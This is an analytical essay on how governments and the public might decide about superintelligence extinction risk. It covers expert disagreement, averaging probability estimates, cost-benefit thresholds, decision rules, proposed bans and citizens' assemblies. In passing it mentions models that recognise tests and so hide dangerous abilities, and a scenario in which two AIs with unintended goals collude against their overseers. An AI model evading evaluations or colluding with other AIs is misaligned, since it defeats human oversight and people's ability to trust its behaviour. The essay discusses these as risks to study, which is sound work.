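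Nearly all AI safety researchers could believe the argument for catastrophe simply because people who find it convincing are more likely to join the field. Suppose 100,000 programmers hear the argument and 2% are convinced. If those 2,000 become safety researchers, nearly everyone in the field will believe the argument, whether or not it is sound. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the argument itself. It isn't evidence against the argument either, since people who study earthquakes also tend to think earthquakes matter.

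Critics have commitments as well. Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, saying that regulations based on "a future fantasy" neglect the technology in front of us. People who have campaigned for years about present harms compete with safety researchers for politicians' attention. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company, according to Alexander. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the culture around p(doom) counterproductive and disclose that Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Hanania's post, in which he asked readers who applied for its jobs to name him as a reference. All of these people may be sincere, but a novice who discounts only one side's views because of its interests will reach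 a biased conclusion.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Alexander gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. People rarely pay that much to promote a claim they don't believe, so their warnings are good evidence that they are sincere. The warnings also give little support to the theory that the industry is advertising itself, because these people now stand to gain less from its profits.

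The case against giving these warnings extra weight is that sincere people are often wrong. Members of religious groups have given away their savings before a predicted end of the world. People who leave a company may also gain attention, moral standing or a new career, and Harford notes that people often make forecasts to attract attention or build a reputation. News reports also cover people who resign in protest more than people who stay. If 1% of a company's 5,000 employees are convinced that AI will kill everyone, 50 people could resign in protest while the other 4,950 kept working without making the news.

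Other employees' silence is hard to interpret, because those who share the worry would also lose money by saying so. A warning that loses the speaker money should therefore remove most of the suspicion that they are lying, but it shouldn't change a novice's p(doom) very much. It deserves more weight if the speaker reports something they saw at work that outsiders can later check.

### Track records

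Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence available to a novice. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right in advance, a novice can conclude that this person has expertise without understanding their methods.

Both sides use this test selectively. Alexander writes that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was, and Cantrill cites Hinton's mistake about radiologists. These records are reasons to discount Pinker's next forecast of AI's abilities and Hinton's next forecast about jobs. Neither record is much evidence about extinction, and in the 2022 tournament forecasters' short-range accuracy had no clear relation to their beliefs about it.

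### When equally good experts disagree

Philosophers have a related debate about disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen holds that both should become much less confident, because they are equally likely to have made the mistake. Adam Elga argues for giving a peer's view the same weight as one's own. Otherwise, you could conclude that you were the better judge merely because your peer kept disagreeing with you.

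Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people started with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One person reads it correctly, and the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the person who reasoned well gives up the right answer. In his later work, Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake, but says people should weigh it together with the original evidence.

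The restaurant case favours Christensen because both friends have a record of getting sums right and a calculator will soon settle the matter. Experts on superintelligence have no comparable record, and nothing will soon settle their disagreement. Elga also accepts that people may not count as peers if they disagree about many related questions. The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks in 2023 disagreed about what counts as good evidence, so each group could deny that the other group's members were its peers. But if both do so, they may just be protecting their existing opinions.

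Kelly's advice is of little use to a novice who hasn't formed a view of the evidence. Even for someone who has, meeting halfway can be ambiguous. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares his own 33% estimate for extinction from AI with the much lower tournament results, and asks whether people should lower their estimates. Halfway between 33% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 17% if he averages the probabilities, but about 4% if he takes the geometric mean of the odds.

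### Averaging the estimates

Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.1%, 3% and 60%. The mean is 21% and the median is 3%. To get the geometric mean of the odds, convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the three together and take the cube root:

(0.001 × 0.031 × 1.5)^(1/3) ≈ 0.036

Odds of 0.036 correspond to a probability of about 3.5%. The table shows how each average responds to changes in the estimates.

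| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 3%, 60% | 21% | 3% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 21% | 3% | 0.36% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 31% | 3% | 6.1% |
| A fourth expert also says 60% | 31% | 31.5% | 8.4% |
| All three experts' odds are divided by five | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The mean is right for a novice who believes that exactly one expert has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean of the odds suits experts who have studied the same evidence and made independent errors, each as likely to double the odds as to halve them. However, a single estimate of 0% makes it zero. The median is a good choice if some experts may exaggerate or answer carelessly, since making an extreme estimate more extreme doesn't change it. But it depends heavily on who is on the panel, as the fourth expert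 shows.

Experts on superintelligence disagree largely because they have incompatible views of how the world works, which is closer to the situation where the mean is appropriate. But a novice doesn't have to trust all three experts equally. If the novice gives the most worried expert a 5% chance of being right and divides the remaining 95% equally between the other two, the weighted mean of their estimates is 4.5%. The novice can use Goldman's five sources of evidence to set these weights, though for superintelligence they will justify only rough weights.

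Any of these averages can be too cautious if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each independently finds evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Each finding multiplies the odds by 11, so a person who knew both should estimate 55%, while all three averages give 10%.

As with surveys, none of these methods removes a bias that the experts share. If all three experts' odds were five times too high, perhaps because the organisers had invited only people who were already worried, the correct averages would be those in the last row of the table. If the experts had all been too complacent, every average would be too low. The estimates may also rest on different assumptions about policy. A reader of Hanania's post suggested that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their low estimates would then be a poor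 argument against regulating AI, because they partly depend on regulation.

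## Deciding when the probabilities are unreliable

Governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone can tell which estimate of the risk is right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The report recommends no particular policy. Hinton and Narayanan advised on it and Kapoor helped write it, so people who disagree sharply about p(doom) could at least work on a common account of the problem.

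In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, convened by the United Nations, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed.

### Whether a state may act on a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should leave estimates of extinction risk out of their decisions. They published this argument in AI as Normal Technology in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, and it concerns legitimacy as well as accuracy. They say a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A company has to obey a law against releasing its model even if it rejects the forecast behind the law, so the government owes the company an explanation and has to get it from the forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can supply one, since no estimate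 of extinction risk comes from a suitable reference class or a tested theory.

They also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Their essay mostly discusses why estimates might be too high, because people cite high estimates to justify restrictions. They would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used those to restrict freedom. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

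Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay, replied that the uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. Englander added that policies should also help if the risk is high.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project (which also published *AI 2027*), similarly objects to the idea that someone who is uncertain enough should act as if they were certain of safety. It recalls a Tyler Cowen article from 3 March 2020 about two reactions to Covid-19. One group extrapolated from the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. The other thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. Governments that waited for proof lost valuable time. This is a single case chosen with hindsight,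 and the paper accepts that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. It concludes only that people should act on their best guess.

A government that lets a company build superintelligence is also making a choice. It exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, on the contested belief that the risk is acceptable, and people who expect to die as a result can reasonably reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state needs a better reason to forbid something than to allow it. Most people would agree up to a point, but governments already require drug companies to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and they don't need an estimate of how many people it would kill to do so.

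The legitimacy argument is strongest against severe restrictions that a government imposes without a public process. It is weaker against measures that impose little burden, or against a ban that a parliament has debated and passed. A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if the probability were above or below some level, which we can often work out.

### The probability at which a measure pays

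Suppose a measure costs c, the catastrophe would cost L, and the measure removes a share r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the measure is p, the expected benefit is r × p × L. The measure is worth its cost when

p > c/(rL)

If a measure costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe (c = 0.001L) and removes a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1), it is worth its cost when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.001/0.1, or 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so the measure is worth its cost if the experts are right but not if the superforecasters are. If the measure cost a hundredth of that amount, the threshold would be 0.01%, far below both medians.

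| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Benefit per $1 if p is 0.38% | Benefit per $1 if p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001L | 1% | $0.38 | $3 |
| 0.00001L | 0.01% | $38 | $300 |

If we value each of the 8.3 billion people alive at $1 million and count nothing else, the expensive measure costs $8.3 trillion, about 7% of a year's world output, and the cheap one costs $83 billion.

The disagreement between the two groups therefore matters a lot for some decisions and hardly at all for others. A government that rejects the cheap measure because the forecasts are unreliable is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%, unless it doubts that the measure would work or thinks it would violate somebody's rights. The risk might be that low, since the public's estimates fell far below 0.01% when people answered in odds, but the government would need a reason to believe it, just as the worried camp needs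 a reason for its own estimate.

The formula also requires the probability of catastrophe without the measure, so a forecast that is low because the forecaster expects regulation is the wrong input. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that with AI it is hard even to define what the risk would be without safety work, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

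The cost c must include more than money. A restriction might delay new medicines or strengthen the largest companies, and work on distant dangers takes up officials' time. Bareis and colleagues want attention to shift from the worst imaginable outcomes to how AI is already built into society. In the formula, neglecting present harms would raise c and so require a higher p.

### When a measure might backfire

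So far r has been positive, but a well-intentioned measure can make things worse. A ban in one country might give the lead to less careful developers elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples, which the AI Futures Project quotes. Keeping powerful AI in few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate the market. Encouraging open-source AI might make society more resilient to ordinary misuse, but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

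Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of removing a fifth of the risk and a 40% chance of backfiring. What matters is the average of the two effects:

| Increase in risk if it backfires | Average r | Threshold if c = 0.001L | Threshold if c = 0.00001L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| 30% | 0 | never pays | never pays |
| 40% | −0.04 | never pays | never pays |

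(The increases are relative, so a 20% increase turns a risk of 1% into 1.2%.)

In the last two rows, no probability of catastrophe could justify the measure, however little sacrifice it requires. In the last row, a higher p makes the measure worse because there is more risk for it to increase. Two people who both put p at 20% may therefore disagree completely about a ban, and people with very different values of p may both support it. Much of the public argument is about p, but the sign of r may matter more, and forecasters have given it much less attention.

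The AI Futures Project thinks the conflict between the two kinds of policy is exaggerated. It does not recommend banning open-source AI while leaving the companies alone, and it expects the companies' systems to become dangerous long before open-source ones do. It argues that rules for the largest developers, or treaties between countries, could reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of losing control. That is possible, but a licence that only giant companies can afford would still protect them from smaller competitors.

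*Cluelessness*, a 2016 paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, distinguishes two cases in which we can't tell whether an act will help or harm. She calls the first simple cluelessness. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change the timing of other people's lives, and so which children they conceive. One of those children's descendants could be a tyrant or could prevent a war. You have no reason to expect either more than the other, so Greaves thinks you can treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

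In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is giving to a charity that saves children's lives, which could affect population growth, and through it the economy and politics, for better or worse. A national pause on AI seems similar, because it would give safety researchers more time but might also weaken the most cautious companies. These effects don't cancel out merely because we can't compare them, so someone facing this choice can't honestly give r as 0.1 or as 0. One response is to prefer measures that are easier to judge as helpful or harmful, such as gathering better evidence about what AI systems can do. Even this carries some risk, because a test that reveals a dangerous ability can also show others how to build it.

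### Tiny chances of vast losses

The threshold falls as the loss grows. The calculation above counted only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, about 1.2 million times the present population. If we count each of them equally and keep the cost at $8.3 trillion, the 1% threshold falls to about 1 in 120 million, and if we count enough possible lives, almost any measure meets the threshold.

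Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly cost. A related thought experiment, Pascal's mugging, from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, doesn't need infinite rewards. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you a thousandfold. You think the chance of being repaid is one in a billion, so you refuse. The mugger then raises the promise to a trillion times the wallet's contents. If you go by expected value, you should now hand it over, and anyone who promises enough could take everything you own.

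Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion, but philosophers disagree about how to avoid it. A government could ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But a developer could then divide a project with a 1% risk into 20,000 steps, each with a risk of one in two million, and the government would ignore every step. The government could instead limit how bad any outcome can count as being. In a large enough disaster, more deaths would then hardly matter, which is also hard to accept.

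The objection applies to p(doom) only if the probabilities are tiny, and neither 3% nor 0.38% is tiny. Most homeowners insure against fire, although the chance of a fire in any given year is well below 1%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications, but they object to the evidence for such a number.

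Pascal's mugging can still arise if r, the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, is tiny. The chance that a measure prevents a catastrophe is r × p, which is 1 in 1,000 for a measure that removes a tenth of a 1% risk. For one citizen's donation or one small country's regulation, it could be less than one in a billion even if p is 20%. Anyone who justifies such an action by the vast number of future lives at stake is relying on a tiny probability.

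### Rules that need no single probability

Under deep uncertainty, a government might stop looking for a single value of p, the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, and use a different decision rule. To compare such rules, suppose that building superintelligence now is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it kills everyone, and that never building it is worth 0. The expected value of building is then 100 − 1,100p, which is positive if p is below about 9%.

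The precautionary principle is the best-known alternative in law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a sensible answer to people who demand proof, but we still need some idea of p and r to know which measures are cost-effective. Stricter versions would forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that such a rule would forbid nearly everything, including many precautions. Nobody can show that a ban on superintelligence is safe either, since it might delay cures or drive the work into secret military laboratories.

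Maximin doesn't use probabilities. You choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, you would never build superintelligence, because 0 is better than −1,000. But you would make the same choice even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion. And if humanity could also die out after a ban, for example because of a secret project, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

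Less extreme rules use a range of probabilities. If a government accepts that p could be anywhere from 0.38% to 20%, building is worth about 96 at the low end and −120 at the high end. A rule of acting only when every probability in the range favors the same choice would not settle whether to build. It would settle whether to adopt the cheap measure in the previous table, provided the government was sure that r was 0.1. The government could instead judge each option by its lowest expected value in the range, and then it would not build. This rule is sensitive to the top of the range. If the top were 10%, the lowest value of building would be −10 and the government would still not build, but if it were 9%, the lowest value would be 1 and it would build. The decision would in effect depend on the estimate of the most worried expert whom the government takes seriously.

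Water planners often can't assign probabilities to the futures they face. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this problem called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for those in which it fails, and revise it until it does acceptably in most of them. For a river, they can simulate rainfall and demand using well-tested models. No such model exists for a superintelligence, so analysts would have to make up both the futures and the effects of each policy, and a plan that works in every future they thought of may still fail in the one that happens.

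Harford describes planners at a large maker of mainframe computers who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hardly considered what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would not have shown that laptops and game consoles would meet much of that demand. A government could likewise estimate p(doom) correctly but prepare for a different catastrophe from the one that occurs.

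The last approach is to keep options open. Extinction is irreversible and a delay usually isn't, so it may be worth paying to learn more before deciding. Suppose that p is 5%, which makes building now worth 45. A delay costs 10, and if superintelligence is dangerous, researchers have a chance k of discovering this in time, in which case nobody builds it. The value of delaying is

95 − 50 × (1 − k) − 10 = 35 + 50k

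If the researchers were certain to find the danger, delaying would be worth 85, almost twice as much as building now. If k, their chance of finding it, is below 20%, they would learn too little to justify the delay. So the case for delaying depends on what people would do with the time.

Waiting for more evidence worked well with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements soon settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of a "speculative" risk, one that might turn out to be zero once we know more, and they put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that sets out their general position, concludes that reducing uncertainty should be a major aim of policy. The AI Futures Project doubts that the category is useful,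 because forecasters also argue about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider speculative. It would presumably still welcome research that reduces uncertainty. But the most informative experiment on superintelligence would be to build one, which would bring the danger closer in a way that tracking an asteroid does not.

A government can also preserve its options by agreeing in advance to stop if a particular warning sign appears. It would then need tests that reliably detect the sign, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed because models increasingly recognise tests. It would also need staff who could act on a warning. LawAI argues that building this capacity will take years, so the work must start before transformative systems exist. This conclusion is among the easier ones to accept because trained inspectors would be useful at almost any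 value of p.

### Resilience or a halt

Narayanan and Kapoor's main proposal is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In May 2026 they defended it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They would pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Even if AI supplies the instructions, a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials and laboratory skill, so society can interfere at those later steps. They point out that automated tools have long been far better than people at finding some software flaws, and that defenders used these freely available tools to make software safer.

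They are much more sceptical of nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can match the best systems within months. Governments might have to license each model and even limit where researchers can travel, and one discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these controls. But AI differs less from nuclear weapons than they suggest, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips that few companies can make. That could make a ban enforceable for some years, though perhaps not permanently.

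Resilience protects well against people who misuse AI, but less well against the danger Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a system that could outwit its defenders. The AI Futures Project imagines a conflict in which the attacker's and the defender's AIs both have goals that nobody intended and make a deal with each other. Better hospital security would do little about that. In the formula, r for resilience may be large for misuse and small for loss of control, so the value of resilience depends on which danger makes up most of p.

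People who consider loss of control the main danger tend to want a halt. An open letter in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing down would not remove the threat and that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide while allowing other AI. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in Britain and the United States. The MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international agreement.

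Amodei had called for a slower pace instead. Senator Bernie Sanders replied that this was not enough. Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to ‘hit the brakes’ on AI* (2026) reports that he appealed for a treaty between the United States and China to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The two countries' leaders met later that month. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, they set up a channel for reporting AI incidents but made no agreement about slowing down, and Donald Trump rejected any interference with AI. Without China and the United States, a halt might only change who builds superintelligence first, and r could be negative.

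A halt until safety is shown also needs a standard of proof, and good behaviour in tests would not be enough. If researchers never agree on a standard, a temporary halt becomes a permanent ban. Supporters might accept that, but they should then include in c everything that superintelligence could have provided. People who put the probability of extinction at 50% or more could still accept that loss if the halt worked, but it would be very hard to justify for someone who puts the probability at 0.38%.

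The two sides make different main proposals but agree on several other measures. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75% allies, because both sides want more disclosure from companies about their systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting, and international cooperation. Disclosure and incident reporting are a very small burden compared with a catastrophe, restrict few people's freedom, and would improve the evidence for later decisions. But in May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete action from the American federal government, even where the two sides agreed, as on transparency and auditing.

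## What public deliberation can and cannot settle

In the rule that a measure is worth its cost when p > c/(rL), the probability of catastrophe (p) and the share of it that the measure removes (r) are matters of fact, even though nobody can measure them yet. The loss (L) and much of the cost (c) depend on what people care about. Lay opinion is weak evidence about p and r, but experts have no special authority over the value judgments in L and c. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to fail but has no special knowledge of how much the people living below it value their homes.

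For superintelligence, the questions of value include how much risk is acceptable for what benefit, who would bear the risk, and who has to approve it. Someone with a terminal illness might accept a 5% chance of extinction in return for a likely cure, while a parent of young children might refuse 0.1%, even if the two agreed on every fact. The risks might also fall on people who don't benefit. Shareholders in an AI company could become very rich if things went well, while a farmer in Malawi who had never used AI would die along with them if things went badly.

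Governments already set limits for smaller risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. If we spread the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction from AI evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the public limit, and the AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600, which is well above it. Better forecasting could in principle show which estimate is right, but not where the limit should be. Many people would want a much stricter limit for a risk that could kill everybody at once.

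### Where facts and values mix

Any estimate of the chance of a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. The 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together did not count a comfortable life under permanent AI control as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes life worthwhile would count it, and would get a higher probability from the same beliefs about AI. Studying AI more closely wouldn't show which definition is right.

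Experts' public statements often mix the two as well. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers can testify that there is a risk, but their opinion counts no more than anyone else's on whether reducing it should come before fighting malaria. Fisher and Severini describe how UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning within two weeks as a reason for global governance of AI. They point out that he presented it as the experts' uniform assessment, although experts were deeply divided.

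Some non-technical questions are about facts rather than values. Fisher and Severini trace the dispute over whether AGI will transform society to disagreements about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people should try to predict, and what path technology follows over the long term. They conclude that the debate needs a wider idea of expertise. That is reasonable, but the answers to the first and last of these questions don't depend on what anybody wants. A historian of technology may know more about technology's long-term path than a programmer does, and most members of the public probably know less than either.

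### What people say they want

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll from the same month in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A ban on superintelligence would leave most AI in place, so we can't infer from this result whether they would support one.

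The table includes results from two other pollsters who had asked about the pace of AI earlier in the year, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
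| YouGov, early May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

Excluding people who told Pew they weren't sure, 75% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, a larger share than in either later poll. The wordings differ, so this doesn't show that concern fell, but there is no sign that the warnings in September 2026 increased it. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports the results of a similar question asked about three weeks after YouGov's first poll. The shares answering "about right" and "too slow" fell, as did the share answering "too fast" among Democrats, Republicans and independents. More people must therefore have given another answer, presumably "not sure".

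People agree much less about who should control AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use. Many people therefore seem to want the government to control AI but don't expect it to.

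The public and experts can also want different policies even when they expect similar futures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, economic growth of 2.5% a year and only a small decline in the share of people in the labour force. Yet the experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Part of this difference may come from values, because an economist with a secure post has less to fear from unemployment than a truck driver. The public may also have overlooked side effects that economists know about. A vote on the two policies wouldn't show whether people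 disagreed about values or about facts.

Pollsters rarely ask people what they would give up to get what they want. Majorities in the AP-NORC poll called human control, jobs, the environment and economic growth all highly important, without having to choose between them. The same answer can also reflect different worries. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, brought up the film *Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A policy that addressed one worry might do nothing about the other. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indicators of how people would judge particular proposals.

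### Asking people after they have learned and argued

A citizens' assembly gives people more time to think about such choices. Organisers select participants partly at random, let them question experts and one another, and ask them for recommendations. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly matched the population in age, sex, education and politics.

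The 40 participants met over two weekends in November 2025. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five issues and approved 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. On average, participants reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start.

Superintelligence was not one of the five issues, even though 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The participants may have considered the danger remote, or thought that Switzerland could do little about it. The choice of speakers may also have influenced them. The introductory talk, by a professor at the centre that organised the assembly, covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects.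 The participants did ask for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself.

A deliberative poll is designed to measure changes of opinion. Researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing papers, hold discussions and sessions with experts, and then ask the same questions again. CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in four countries about generative AI, which Stanford University ran with Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that some of the participants' opinions changed substantially.

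The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* covers a later forum on AI agents, held in November 2025 with 503 people from the United States and India. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. During the discussions they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the forum, though outside organisations checked the briefing papers for balance.

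People's opinions can also change because of the news, so a control group is useful. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes an October 2025 poll that compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, and 52 participants from Colorado with a control group of 67. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about matters such as jobs, healthcare and housing.

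Discussion does little to change some opinions. In December 2024, the public consultation project vTaiwan held a workshop on AI regulation where participants discussed the five statements that had most divided people online. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, a 2025 paper on the project, reports that only 30% changed their opinion on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, and interprets this as a sign of entrenched positions.

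None of these groups took up superintelligence. According to Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, neither did the 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities and the public who met for a day in spring 2026. They made recommendations about skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. *World citizen assembly about AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies unless somebody raised it. It also warns that an early assembly could do harm. In its example, if a world assembly in the early 1970s had concluded that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, governments might have cited that conclusion for decades.

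### When a group judges better than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each has the same chance q of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n,k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

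where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For three people who are each right 60% of the time, this gives 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Larger groups give more extreme results:

| Each person's chance of being right | 41 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 74% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 26% | 16% | 0.1% |

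A large group is therefore almost certain to be wrong if its members do slightly worse than chance. Nobody can measure q for questions about superintelligence, but people have done badly on some easier questions about AI. For example, most of the experts and most of the public on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to score below 90% on FrontierMath in 2030, a mark it passed in 2026. A majority vote in either group would have been wrong, and adding more people of the same kind would only have made that error more certain.

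The errors aren't independent either, because people follow the same news and everyone in an assembly hears the same speakers. Suppose a briefing supports the right answer 60% of the time, and each listener has a 70% chance of being right when it does and a 45% chance when it doesn't. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the first row of the table. But the majority in a group of 41 is now right only about 70% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 only about 60%, because the larger group almost always sides with the briefing.

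Discussion makes people's errors less independent, but it can also make each person more likely to be right. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people expressed for a position during discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion would shift. The link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but not when their arguments were novel. People may therefore be weighing reasons as well as following one another. Weighing reasons helps when someone in the group can check them, but a well-justified forecast about superintelligence can still be wrong without anyone noticing.

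Condorcet's theorem supports majority votes on values only if questions about values have right answers that people tend to find. The better reason to ask the public how much risk is acceptable is that they would bear that risk.

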